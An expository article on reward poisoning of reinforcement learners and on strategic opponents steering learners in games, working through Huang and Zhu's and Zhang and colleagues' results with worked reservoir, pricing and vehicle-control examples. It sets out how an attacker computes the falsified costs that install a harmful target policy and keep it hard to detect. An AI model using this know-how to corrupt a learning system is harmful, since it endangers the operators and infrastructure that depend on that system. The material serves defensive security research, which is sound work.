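# Falsifying a reinforcement learner's rewards, and manipulating a learner through play in games

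## How a learner uses its reward signal, and two ways to exploit it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and shifts its later choices towards actions that scored well. Because the program learns mainly from its rewards, anyone who can influence them can influence what it learns. In reward falsification, also known as reward poisoning, an attacker changes the reward on its way to the program so that it differs from what the environment produced. In a game, a strategic player, meaning an opponent who knows how the program learns and plans around it, can get a similar result without falsifying the rewards. The player chooses moves whose genuine payoffs lead the program towards the behaviour the player wants.

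An online shop might use a program to set the price of one product. Each day the program charges a high or a low price, reads the day's profit and adjusts. Someone who breaks into the connection between the payment system and the program can lower the reported profit on every high-price day. The program will then drift towards the low price, even if the high price earns the shop more. If the connection is secure, every profit figure the program receives is correct, but a rival shop selling the same product can still manipulate it. When the rival changes its price, customers switch shops, which changes the program's profit. A rival who knows the learning rule can match the high price often enough to keep the program charging it, and undercut it on the other days.

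Simulated rivals have done something close to this. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, took three pricing programs from the economics literature, all trained with Q-learning, a standard method, and set each against a rival that began with no knowledge of its strategy. The rival tried different prices, recorded how the program reacted, then searched the record for the most profitable sequence of prices. Two of the programs made no profit, while the rival averaged 0.600 and 0.243 per round. The third made 0.229 against the rival's 0.363. The programs had stopped learning, though, so the rival was exploiting fixed strategies. When Rocher and colleagues let a program retrain, it regained high profits.

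The pricing program is best read as a worked example, because it is unclear how far any of this applies to real shops. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set prices for about a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon. But Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, see no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and Q-learning learns too slowly for a live market, according to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025).

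### Q-learning

The usual model of a learner's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The most important assumption here, which Hartline (2026) points to in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, is that the distribution of the reward and the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a profit of 10 tomorrow is worth 9 today, and the same profit in two days is worth 8.1.

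The Q-value of an action in a state is the reward the learner can expect in the long run if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average, over possible next states s′, of the largest Q(s′, b))

A learner that knew all the transition probabilities could solve these equations directly. Q-learning is for a learner that does not know them. It keeps a table of estimates, the Q-table, and after each step corrects the one entry it has just tried:

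new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (largest Q-value in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

The step size α, or learning rate, controls how far the entry moves. Suppose the shop is in its busy season, the program charges the high price, and the Q-table holds 10 for that choice and 9.9 for the low price. The day's profit is 8, the season turns quiet, and the best entry for the quiet season is 6. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bracket is 8 + 5.4 − 10 = 3.4, and the high-price entry rises to 10.34. The formula doesn't check where r came from, so if an attacker reports a profit of 2 instead of 8, the bracket is −2.6 and the entry falls to 9.74. That is below the low price's 9.9, so one false figure has reversed the program's preference in the busy season.

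Some papers use costs instead of rewards. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Huang and Zhu (2019) have a learner that minimises its total discounted cost, so it uses the smallest Q-value where a reward-maximising learner uses the largest. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and the mathematics is otherwise the same. To make an action attractive, an attacker therefore lowers its cost instead of raising its reward.

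The table converges to the true Q-values if the environment is an MDP, the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate. A rival breaks the MDP assumption, because the profit from a high price then depends on what the rival does, which may depend on the whole history of play. The program still treats that profit as a property of the price. Hartline describes Q-learning as misspecified in this setting.

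Studies of repeated games often use a version with a single state. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, give each action b one entry q(b), and after the learner plays b and receives the payoff u, the entry becomes

q(b) + α × [u − q(b)]

The other entries stay the same. The learner considers only the current round, so the discount term disappears. It chooses each action b with probability proportional to exp(q(b)/τ), a rule known as softmax, where τ controls how much it experiments. If the entries are 2.8 for the high price and 2 for the low one, the learner chooses the high price 69 per cent of the time when τ = 1 and more than 99.9 per cent when τ = 0.1.

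### Games, and what a player can expect from them

In a normal-form game, the players choose their actions at the same time, and a fixed table gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models price competition with the following table, which lists the program's profit first and the rival's second.

| | Rival: high price | Rival: low price |
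|---|---|---|
| Program: high price | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| Program: low price | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

A best response is an action that pays the most against a given choice by the other side. The program's best response is the low price whether the rival's price is high, since 9 beats 8, or low, since −1 beats −3. The high price is therefore a dominated action, meaning that another action does better whatever the rival does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In this game's only Nash equilibrium, both firms charge the low price and lose 1 each, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

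A learner in this game need not end up there. Suppose the pricing program uses the one-state rule with α = 0.1, entries of 2.8 for the high price and 2 for the low, and a τ so close to zero that it always takes the larger entry. When the rival undercuts it, the program earns −3 and its high-price entry drops to 2.22. That is still above 2, so the program charges the high price again the next day. This time the rival matches it, the program earns 8, and the entry climbs back to about 2.8. The rival can repeat this indefinitely, for an average profit of 8.5 a day against the program's 2.5. If the program tried the low price on a day when the rival was charging the high one, it would earn 9, its low-price entry would jump to 2.7, and it would switch to the low price. Two days of low prices from the rival, at a loss of 1 a day, would push that entry just below 2 and return the program to the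 high price.

Far less deliberate choices can also steer a learner. In a model by Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, each firm chooses only how fast its own program learns, once, before the market opens. Each program shifts towards the low price at a speed proportional to the gain from doing so, which is 1 against a high-price rival and 2 against a low-price one. A program that cuts its price sooner therefore makes the other cut sooner too. In their numerical example, both programs start with a 90 per cent chance of choosing the high price, and one firm's program learns at speed 1. The other firm earns most with a speed of about 0.91, even though the low price is the better action from the first day and both programs are certain to reach it.

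A learner's regret is the total payoff it would have received from playing the best single action in every round, against the moves the opponent actually made, minus the payoff it did receive. Over two days of the rival's scheme, the program earns −3 + 8 = 5. Charging the low price on both days would have earned −1 + 9 = 8, so the regret is 3, or 1.5 a day. This comparison holds the rival's prices fixed. If the program had always charged the low price, a real rival would have done the same, and the program would have lost 1 a day.

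A no-regret learner has regret per round that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the sequence of payoffs. Hartline shows that such a learner must randomise, because an opponent who could predict its next action could make that action pay 0 and every other action pay 1. One no-regret algorithm, exponential weights, gives exponentially more probability to actions that have paid more in the past. For payoffs between 0 and 1, k actions and n rounds, Hartline shows that its expected regret per round is at most 2√(ln k / n), or about 0.017 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

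Swap regret is a stricter test. It measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, where each action can have a different replacement. Suppose a program with three prices, A, B and C, charges A on two weekdays and B on two weekend days, and earns 3 each day, for a total of 12. On each weekday, B would have earned 0 and C would have earned 4. On each weekend day, A and C would both have earned 0. No single price beats 12, since charging A every day earns 6, B earns 6 and C earns 8. But replacing A with C and keeping B earns 14, so the swap regret is 2. A no-swap-regret learner's swap regret per round also shrinks to zero.

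*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) uses the Stackelberg value to measure how much a player could earn from an opponent who does not need to learn. This value is the most the player can earn by committing to one mixed strategy (fixed probabilities for its actions) when the opponent knows the commitment and plays a best response. Commitment gains nothing in the pricing game, because the low price is the best response to everything, but it helps in the next game. The payoff of the leader, the player who commits, is listed first.

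| | Follower: left | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader: bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top dominates bottom, so in the Nash equilibrium the leader plays top, the follower plays left and the leader earns 2. If the leader can commit to bottom, the follower's best response is right and the leader earns 3. If the leader commits to a coin toss between top and bottom, the follower is indifferent, and if the follower then plays right, the leader earns 3.5, which is the Stackelberg value. By choosing bottom slightly more often than top, the leader can make right strictly better for the follower and still earn almost 3.5. Deng and colleagues note that the Stackelberg value is never below what the leader would earn in a Nash equilibrium.

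A player's security value is the highest average payoff it can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. In the game above, the leader can guarantee 2 by playing top. In the pricing game, each firm can guarantee −1 by charging the low price. Sometimes a player must randomise to get the best guarantee. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Always showing heads guarantees that player only −1, while tossing the coin guarantees an average of 0.

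### Describing an attack

A claim that an attacker can mislead a learner means little unless it specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what penalty the change carries. Huang and Zhu set these out for an attacker who falsifies the learner's cost signal. The attacker may want to make the learner's true costs as high as possible, or to make it adopt a particular target policy. Huang and Zhu classify attackers by how much they know about the environment, from everything to nothing. The attacker may also be limited in what it can change, for instance to small alterations, to the sign of the signal, or to a few states. It subtracts the penalty for the attack from its gain. The penalty might be the number of falsified signals or the total distance between true and false ones, and setting it to infinity for certain changes rules them out.

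The same questions apply to a strategic player, with different answers. In the model that Arslantas and colleagues use, the player wants to maximize its own discounted payoff, knows the payoff table and the opponent's learning rule, and sees every move. Rocher and colleagues assume much less knowledge. Their rival had to discover by trial how the programs react, and needed between 420 and 1,451 steps to be sure of the best price sequence. In both cases the player can change only its own actions, and manipulating the learner means giving up some of its own payoff. In the pricing scheme above, the rival earns 8 on each day it matches the high price, when undercutting would have earned it 9.

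Some other failures resemble reward falsification but need different remedies. Random reward noise also gives the learner wrong rewards, but the errors come from faulty sensors or software bugs, and nobody chooses them. Changing a trained program's observations at test time makes it act on a false picture of the current state but leaves its policy unchanged. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this separately from poisoning the program's training. In practice, changing observations can also falsify the reward. In Huang and Zhu's example, a drone's reward depends on its distance from a destination as measured by GPS, so a fake GPS signal falsifies both. Finally, a learner can find a loophole in its own reward, as when a pricing program books profits on goods the shop cannot deliver. That learner receives exactly the reward its designers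 specified, and no attacker or opponent is involved.

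## Huang and Zhu: fixed falsification of a Q-learner's costs

The simplest way to falsify a learner's costs is to fix in advance the cost it will receive for each action in each state. If an action really costs −5 and the attacker has chosen 20, the learner receives 20 every time. Huang and Zhu (2019) worked out what such an attacker can make a Q-learner do and how large the false costs have to be. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, their 2020 book chapter, restated these results and added an analysis of a second learning method.

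### What the attacker wants and knows

Huang and Zhu's results concern the attacker who wants to install a target policy w†, and not the one who only wants to raise the learner's true costs. The attacker chooses the false costs c̃ to maximise

1[the learner adopts w†] − AttackCost(c̃)

where the first term is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Huang and Zhu divide attackers into four classes by what they know. An omniscient attacker knows the transition probabilities and the true cost of every action in every state, and sees every state and action as they occur. A peer attacker knows what the learner would know if nobody interfered, namely the states, actions and true costs so far. An ignorant attacker sees only the stream of costs, and a blind attacker sees nothing.

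An omniscient or peer attacker can make the false cost depend on the state, the action and the true cost. An ignorant attacker has to apply a single formula to the true cost, so if two actions have the same true cost, it can't make one look better than the other. The main results below use the transition probabilities, which only the omniscient attacker knows from the start. A peer attacker would first have to estimate them from what it observes, and Huang and Zhu do not analyse that case.

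### Is a consistent falsification hard to detect?

Huang and Zhu call an attack "stealthy" if the learner receives the same false cost every time it takes the same action in the same state. In the chapter the false cost may also depend on the next state. Such an attack is non-adaptive, meaning it does not depend on what the learner has learned so far.

The 2019 paper describes stealthy attacks as hard to detect, which is partly right. If the true cost of an action never varies, a learner that receives −5 for it on Monday and 20 on Tuesday has evidence of tampering, and a consistent attacker never provides that evidence. But consistent false costs can still be of any size. An operator who knows roughly what each action should cost, or who compares a few reported costs with the accounts, could catch a fixed falsification at least as easily as a varying one, because every check on that action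 would show the same discrepancy. Real costs also tend to fluctuate. Under the 2019 definition, the false cost of an action in a state is a single number, so an attacker who substituted it for a shop's daily profits would be easy to notice because the figure would never change.

In the case study in Huang and Zhu's chapter, the attacker reports a cost of 20 in a state whose true cost is 1. This would be easy to spot, because no state in the example has a true cost above 10. Neither work runs an attack against a detector, so the claim about stealth remains an assumption. Consistency does guarantee that the learner's estimates converge.

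### Why the learner still converges

A Q-learner under a fixed attack is in the same position as an undisturbed Q-learner in a different MDP, with the same states, actions and transition probabilities but with the false costs in place of the true ones. The standard convergence theory therefore applies. Huang and Zhu show that if the false costs are bounded and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the Q-table converges with probability 1 to the only table Q̃ that satisfies

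Q̃(i, a) = c̃(i, a) + β × Σⱼ p(i, j, a) × (smallest Q̃-value in state j)

Here β is the discount factor and p(i, j, a) is the probability that action a takes the learner from state i to state j. There is only one such table because the right-hand side is a contraction. If two tables differ by at most m in every entry, applying the formula to both gives tables that differ by at most βm. Applying it repeatedly therefore converges to the same table from any starting table.

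An attacker with a target policy wants the learner to converge, because it can then calculate in advance what the learner will converge to. Inconsistent costs might be better for an attacker who wanted to stop the learner from learning anything.

Huang and Zhu's proof doesn't show how quickly the attack works. Their version of Q-learning updates every entry of the table at every step, using a simulated next state for each. A learner that can update an entry only after visiting its state may take much longer. Zhang and co-authors later criticised fixed attacks for being slow.

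### How far the Q-values can move

Let d be the largest change the attacker makes to any cost, and m the largest resulting change in any Q-value. Each Q-value is a cost plus a discounted average of the smallest Q-values in the next states. The cost changes by at most d. The smallest Q-value in a state changes by at most m, and discounting reduces this to βm. So m ≤ d + βm, and therefore

m ≤ d / (1 − β)

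With β = 0.8, no Q-value can change by more than five times the largest change in any cost. The chapter calls this theorem "No Butterfly Effect" because a small falsification cannot cause a large change in the Q-values.

The bound is exact when the attacker adds d to every cost. Each Q-value then rises by d + βd + β²d + … = d/(1 − β). This attack does not change the learner's behaviour, because it raises the Q-values of all actions by the same amount. The Q-values can therefore move as far as the bound allows without the attacker achieving anything, so the bound is a poor guide to how much falsification an attack needs.

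### The reservoir

Huang and Zhu illustrate their results with a hydroelectric reservoir. The learner controls a valve that, when open, lets water through the turbine. The water can be at three levels. An open valve produces electricity, which counts as a negative cost, and a shut valve at the highest level risks an overflow, which has a cost of 30. The costs and probabilities are invented. With β = 0.8 and no interference, the learner arrives at the following Q-values.

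| Water level | Cost if shut | Cost if open | Q-value if shut | Q-value if open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 30 | −5 | 8.71 | −26.61 |
| Middle | 6 | −10 | −15.48 | −27.19 |
| Lowest | 0 | 0 | −19.12 | −15.30 |

The learner minimises cost, so it opens the valve at the highest and middle levels and shuts it at the lowest. Shutting it there has no immediate benefit, but lets the water rise to levels where it can generate electricity. After one step, the level is still the lowest with probability 0.4, the middle with probability 0.5 and the highest with probability 0.1. The water stays at the lowest level if the valve is open there, and at the highest if the valve is shut, in which case the learner incurs the cost of 30 again at every step.

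Suppose the attacker wants the valve shut at the highest level and accepts the learner's choices at the other two. How much must the attacker falsify?

### The robust region

When two actions are nearly tied, even a very small change in the Q-values can reverse the learner's choice between them. Huang and Zhu express this by measuring the distance between the set of all Q-tables that lead to one policy and the set of all that lead to another. The distance is always zero, whichever two policies one compares, since each set contains tables that are arbitrarily close to a tie. What protects a learner is the distance from its own true Q-table to the nearest table that leads to the target policy, which they write as D. The Q-values cannot move more than 1/(1 − β) times as far as the costs, so the attacker cannot install the target policy unless it changes some cost by at least

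(1 − β) × D

They call the set of cost tables closer than this to the true costs the robust region.

In the reservoir, the attacker has to reverse the order of 8.71 and −26.61. The nearest table that does so moves both numbers to their midpoint, which changes each by half the gap of 35.32. So D = 17.66, and the robust region has radius 0.2 × 17.66 = 3.532. Huang and Zhu conclude that an attacker who can change one cost by at most 3.5 can never get the valve shut at the highest level.

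That is correct, but the attacker needs far more than 3.532. Huang and Zhu do not calculate how much more, but it follows from their costs and transition probabilities. Suppose the attacker lowers the cost of a shut valve at the highest level by x and raises the other five costs by x. Raising all six costs by x would add 5x to every Q-value and change no preference. Compared with that uniform rise, the cost of the shut valve at the highest level is 2x lower, so the gap of 35.32 closes when x reaches 17.66. This happens to equal D, and it is five times the certified radius. An attacker who can alter only that one cost, as in their illustration, must lower it by the whole 35.32, from 30 to about −5.3. For that attacker, the certified radius understates the required change by a factor of ten.

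The radius also depends on the target policy, and it can be small for a harmful one. At the lowest level, the two Q-values differ by only 3.82. If an attacker wants the valve open at every level, so that the reservoir never refills, D is 1.91 and the certified radius is 0.38. By the same calculation, the attacker succeeds once it can change every cost by slightly more than 1.91, or the cost of an open valve at the lowest level by slightly more than 3.82. A falsification well inside the robust region for the overflow policy can therefore empty the reservoir. Huang and Zhu point out that an attacker who cannot achieve its first goal can switch to a policy with a smaller robust region.

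Huang and Zhu suggest that the learner can also use the region to estimate how robust it is, provided it knows which policy the attacker wants. The learner would also need the true Q-values, because D depends on them, but a learner already under attack has only the false ones. They leave defences to future work.

### How the Q-values respond to each false cost

The bound limits how far the table can move, but an attacker also needs to know in which direction a given false cost will push it. Huang and Zhu show that as long as the learner's policy stays the same, the Q-values respond linearly. If the attacker adds h(i, a) to the cost of each action a in each state i, and the learner's policy is w both before and after, then Q(i, a) rises by

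h(i, a) + β × Σⱼ p(i, j, a) × H(j)

where H(j) is the discounted sum of all the added costs the learner would meet if it started in state j and followed w. The first term is the added cost of the action itself, and the second is what the learner will pay later because of it. The true costs do not appear in this formula, which depends only on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the policy.

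When the policy changes, the learner follows a different path, and a different formula of the same kind applies. The graph of any Q-value against a single false cost is therefore a chain of straight segments whose slope changes only where the policy changes.

Huang and Zhu check this in a version of the reservoir where shutting the valve at the highest level costs 9 instead of 30. They alter the six costs by amounts between −0.2 and 2. The Q-value increases calculated from the formula range from 3.74 to 5.68 and match those in the learner's new table. The policy does not change. The general bound on the rise is 10.

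The attacker can therefore change the learner's policy in one state without falsifying the costs in that state. In the reservoir, altering a cost at the middle level can make the learner open the valve at the lowest level. The only reason to save water at the lowest level is the benefit of reaching a higher one, and that reason disappears if the cost at the middle level looks high.

### The inequalities for a target policy

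These linear formulas lead to an exact test of whether a set of false costs will work. Let V†(i) be the total discounted cost, under the false costs, of starting in state i and following the target policy for ever. The learner adopts the target policy if and only if, for every state i and every action a that the target policy does not choose there,

c̃(i, a) + β × Σⱼ p(i, j, a) × V†(j) > V†(i)

The left side is the cost of taking action a once and then following the target policy, and the right side is the cost of following the target policy throughout. If no single departure lowers the cost, the target policy is optimal for the false costs, and the Q-learner converges to it. V† is easy to compute because the target policy is fixed. It solves a set of linear equations, which gives V† = (I − βP†)⁻¹c̃†, where P† holds the transition probabilities under the target policy and c̃† holds the false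 costs of its actions.

An attacker that can falsify every cost without limit can make the learner adopt any policy. It can choose any costs for the target actions, as long as it sets the costs of the other actions high enough. Huang and Zhu do this for a policy that shuts the valve at the highest level and opens it at the other two. They set the costs of the three target actions to 3, 2 and 1, from the highest level to the lowest. The inequalities then require a cost above 7.4 for an open valve at the highest level, above −2.34 for a shut valve at the middle level and above −0.66 for a shut valve at the lowest. They choose 10.86, −1.34 and 0.34. The learner's Q-values for the target actions are then 15, 7.14 and 5, lower than the 18.46, 8.15 and 5.99 for the alternatives, so it adopts the attacker's policy at every level.

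An omniscient attacker who wants to change the costs as little as possible looks for the false costs closest to the true ones that satisfy all the inequalities. The inequalities are linear in the false costs, so if the attacker measures distance by the square root of the sum of squared changes, this optimisation problem is convex. Every local optimum is then global, and standard software solves the problem quickly. If the attacker instead wants to falsify as few entries of the table as possible, the problem becomes combinatorial and generally much harder.

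The inequalities also confirm the figure of 17.66 for the overflow policy (again, a calculation from Huang and Zhu's numbers and not one of theirs). For an open valve at the highest level, the condition works out as

c̃(highest, open) > 3 × c̃(highest, shut) − 1.10 × c̃(middle, open) − 0.90 × c̃(lowest, shut)

With the true costs, the left-hand side is −5 and the right-hand side is about 101, a shortfall of 105.97. If the attacker can move each of these costs by x in the direction that helps it most, it makes up x + 3x + 1.10x + 0.90x = 6x of the shortfall, so x must exceed 105.97/6 ≈ 17.66. Changes of that size also satisfy the conditions at the middle and lowest levels, provided the attacker raises the costs of the unwanted actions there too.

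### When a few states are enough

An attacker may be able to falsify costs only in some states, perhaps because it has broken into only one of several sensors. The inequalities for the other states must still hold with their true costs. The attacker can influence those inequalities only through V†, by changing the future costs the learner expects.

Huang and Zhu give a condition under which this is enough whatever the true costs are. There must be a combination of changes to the costs of the target actions in the attacker's own states that eases every inequality in the untouched states at once. If there is, the attacker can scale the changes up until all of those inequalities hold, then raise the costs of the unwanted actions in its own states until the remaining inequalities hold too. Whether such a combination exists depends only on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and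 the target policy, and can be checked with a linear program.

In the reservoir, an attacker who can falsify costs only at the highest level can still make the learner adopt the policy that shuts the valve there and opens it at the other two levels. Under this policy, the water stays at the highest level once it has reached it. If the attacker raises the cost of a shut valve at that level, the learner opens the valve at the middle and lowest levels to keep the water from getting there. The attacker then raises the cost of an open valve at the highest level even further, so that the learner keeps the valve shut if the water does reach it. The true cost of 30 for a shut valve is already high enough, so the attacker only has to raise the reported cost of an open valve at the highest level from −5 to just over 112.67. I calculated this figure by putting the true costs into Huang and Zhu's inequalities.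 It shows how large the falsification can become when the attacker controls little, and the theorem sets no limit on its size.

The condition can also fail. If neither the target policy nor some alternative action ever leads from an untouched state to a state the attacker controls, no falsification can affect the choice between them. The attack can then work only if the true costs happen to favour the target action there.

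### Estimating the cost of a fixed policy

In the chapter, Huang and Zhu add temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the long-run cost of a given policy but does not choose actions. The learner follows the policy and, after each step, compares its estimate for the current state with the cost it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It then corrects its estimates for recently visited states. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 determines how far back each correction reaches. When there are too many states for a table, the learner instead fits a formula with a few adjustable weights.

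If the falsification is fixed and bounded, the learner again converges, but this time to the wrong weights. Huang and Zhu prove that the estimates the learner forms from false costs differ from those it would have formed from true costs by at most 1/(1 − β) times the size of the falsification. The difference and the falsification are each measured as a root mean square over the states, weighted by how often the policy visits each one.

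λ does not appear in this bound, and they conclude that the choice of λ has no effect on robustness. That goes a little further than the theorem, because two learners can share an upper bound and still suffer different errors. λ does affect the bound on the error that is present without any attack, which arises because a formula with few weights cannot fit every state exactly. With λ = 1 the learner finds the best fit the formula allows. With λ = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, its error may be up to 2.3 times as large.

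The case study is a random walk along a row of 20 states. At each step the process moves left or right with equal probability, except that at either end it stays put half the time. The true cost rises from 1 at the left end to 10 in the middle and falls back to 1 at the right end. The learner uses a discount factor of 0.9 and a path of 100,000 steps to fit a quadratic curve with three weights to the long-run cost of each state. The attacker falsifies only the rightmost state's cost, reporting it as 20 instead of 1. Huang and Zhu find that the learner's estimates then deviate widely from the true values in other states as well.

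Much of that spread is due to the curve. The chapter does not separate the two effects, but they can be separated using its costs and probabilities. If the learner kept a separate estimate for each state, the false cost would raise the last state's estimate by about 71 and the first state's by about 0.02. With the quadratic curve and λ = 1, the first state's estimate rises by about 8, and the seventh's falls by nearly 6. The learner has only three weights, so it can't bend the curve upwards at one end without moving it elsewhere. The error, averaged over the states as the theorem prescribes, is about 19, within the bound of 42.5. An attacker may thus benefit from how a learner generalises between states, even in states where the attacker has falsified nothing.

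### Continuous states: linear-quadratic control

Many control systems have infinitely many possible states. Huang and Zhu (2022) studied a standard model of such systems in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*. In this model, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus random noise, and the cost is a quadratic function of the current state and the control. The best policy computes the control by multiplying the state by a matrix and adding a constant. The attacker replaces the coefficients of the true cost function with false ones.

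The shift in the policy is again at most proportional to the falsification, but the proof covers only sufficiently small falsifications. Finding the smallest attack is again a convex problem. However, the attacker can no longer install any policy it likes, because the false costs must still form a quadratic function of the required kind, and some policies are not optimal for any such function. These include every policy that leaves the system unstable and even some that keep it stable. Huang and Zhu derive a test for whether the attacker can install a given policy, building on work that goes back to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked which policies are optimal for some cost function.

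In their simulation, a vehicle moving in three dimensions should learn to come to rest at the origin, but the attacker wants it to stop at a dangerous position, (1, 0, −1). One learner uses a stored dataset of 400 steps recorded under random controls. The attacker falsifies the costs in the dataset by 2.296 per cent, measured as the length of the vector of changes divided by that of the vector of true costs. To stop at the attacker's position, the policy needs added constants of 0.53, 0 and −0.53, and the learner learns 0.58, −0.04 and −0.53. A second learner updates its policy while it drives. The attacker feeds it false costs throughout, and it learns constants of 0.52, 0.01 and −0.51.

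Huang and Zhu also change what counts as a consistent attack. A vehicle with a continuous position and velocity almost never returns to exactly the same state, so requiring the same false cost on every visit to a state would exclude nothing. They instead require all the false costs to fit a single quadratic formula, so that a learner trying to fit one finds no irregularity. They present this as an advantage over a 2019 paper by Yuzhe Ma and colleagues, *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, which also falsifies costs in stored data. They also claim as an advantage that their problem is convex and has an exact solution, although Ma and colleagues claim a convex problem and a guaranteed optimum too.

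The 2.3 per cent falsification is an average over a dataset in which the largest costs dominate, so it can understate the change where costs are small. For the learner that updates as it drives, Huang and Zhu give the coefficients of the false cost function, from which one can calculate the false cost at the position where the attacker wants the vehicle to stop. The true cost of resting there is 2 per step, but the learner receives about 0.58, so an operator who checked that point would find the reported cost more than 70 per cent too low.

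## Zhang and co-authors: falsification that follows the learner's progress

An attacker who can see the learner's Q-table does not have to fix its false rewards in advance. It can choose to change rewards only when doing so will alter one of the learner's preferences, and it can use false rewards to lead the learner to a state the learner would otherwise rarely visit. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) asked how large the changes must be for such an attack to work, and how much time it saves compared with an attack that fixes its false rewards in advance.

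### What the attacker sees and what it wants

The learner uses Q-learning and explores by picking a random action with probability ε. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. After each action, the attacker sees the state, the action, the next state, the true reward and the whole Q-table. It then adds a number δ to the reward, and the learner updates its table with the sum. At every step δ must lie between −Δ and Δ, where Δ is the attack bound. The attacker also knows the transition probabilities, the reward function and the learner's settings, so only the outcomes of future random draws are unknown to it.

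For each state, the attacker lists the actions it would accept. It accepts every action in states it does not care about, and the rest are its target states. The attacker's loss is the number of steps on which the Q-table favours an unacceptable action in at least one target state. Zhang and colleagues call an attack feasible if the expected loss over an infinite run is finite, which means the learner eventually adopts the target policy and keeps it.

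Unlike Huang and Zhu's attacker, this one can alter every reward forever without adding to its loss, as long as each change stays within the bound. The loss depends on the table, not the learner's behaviour, so a wrong preference counts in full even in a state the learner never visits.

The motivating example is a chatbot that learns from users' reactions. It compliments a malicious user, who answers angrily so that the chatbot registers a negative reward. Zhang and colleagues also mention Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release. The attacker in the model is much better informed than these users, who cannot read a Q-table. This makes the results on when attacks fail more convincing, since they hold even against such an attacker, but it makes the results on when attacks succeed less convincing.

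### How far the attacker can push the Q-values

Under an adaptive attack, the Q-table may never settle, because the attacker can keep changing what it reports for the same action. Huang and Zhu's convergence proof then no longer applies, but Zhang and colleagues show that their bound on the distance from the true Q-values, Q*, still holds in the long run:

Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

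Strictly, the proof allows a further error that shrinks to zero, but this makes no difference to what follows.

We can compare the learner with two imaginary ones that start from the same table and go through the same states and actions. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the other the true reward minus Δ. If the real table lies between the two imaginary tables before an update, it still does afterwards, because both the reward and the estimate for the next state lie between theirs. The imaginary learners receive consistent rewards, so by the usual theory their tables converge to Q* + Δ/(1 − γ) and Q* − Δ/(1 − γ).

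The imaginary learners would have chosen different actions on their own, but Q-learning converges however the actions are chosen, provided that every action is tried in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at the right rate. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the learner can correct any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random fluctuations die out.

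### When every attack fails

To reverse a preference between two actions, the attacker can lower the Q-value of one and raise that of the other, each by at most Δ/(1 − γ). It can therefore close a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). This gives two thresholds:

Δ1 = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state

Δ2 = (1 − γ)/2 × the largest gap that the attacker has to reverse

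If Δ is below Δ1, the learner ends up preferring the optimal action in every state, whatever the attacker does. If Δ is below Δ2, the attacker cannot sustain its target policy, although it may still mislead the learner in states where the gap is smaller.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with a row of five states. The learner can move left or right, and it receives a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to move right everywhere. The attacker wants the learner to move right in every state except the leftmost, where it should keep moving left into the wall. In that state, moving right is worth 0.385 and moving left is worth 0.247. This gap of 0.139 is the smallest in the chain and the only one the attacker has to reverse, so Δ1 and Δ2 are both 0.0069.

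Δ2 equals the radius of Huang and Zhu's robust region, (1 − γ) × D, when distance is measured by the largest change in any entry, because D is then half the largest gap. Both formulas give 3.53 for the overflow policy in the reservoir. Zhang and colleagues add that the limit holds for any sequence of false rewards, including one that responds to everything the learner does. An operator who can keep every change below this limit need not worry whether the attacker is watching the Q-table.

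They suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions are far apart. Multiplying every reward by ten widens the gaps tenfold, but this helps only if Δ stays the same. If the attacker is limited only by a filter that rejects implausible rewards, the filter would have to let larger rewards through, and Δ would grow too. The factor 1 − γ also makes the guarantee weak for far-sighted learners. For a given gap, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the thresholds to a tenth.

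### When a fixed falsification is enough

Zhang and colleagues also give a threshold Δ3 above which an attack is certain to succeed, and a non-adaptive one is sufficient. The attacker works backwards from the Q-table it wants. Starting from the true table, it raises the Q-values of acceptable actions in the target states by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers those of unacceptable actions by the same amount. It then finds the rewards for which this new table would be correct:

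false reward = new Q(s, a) − γ × (the average, over possible next states, of the largest new Q-value there)

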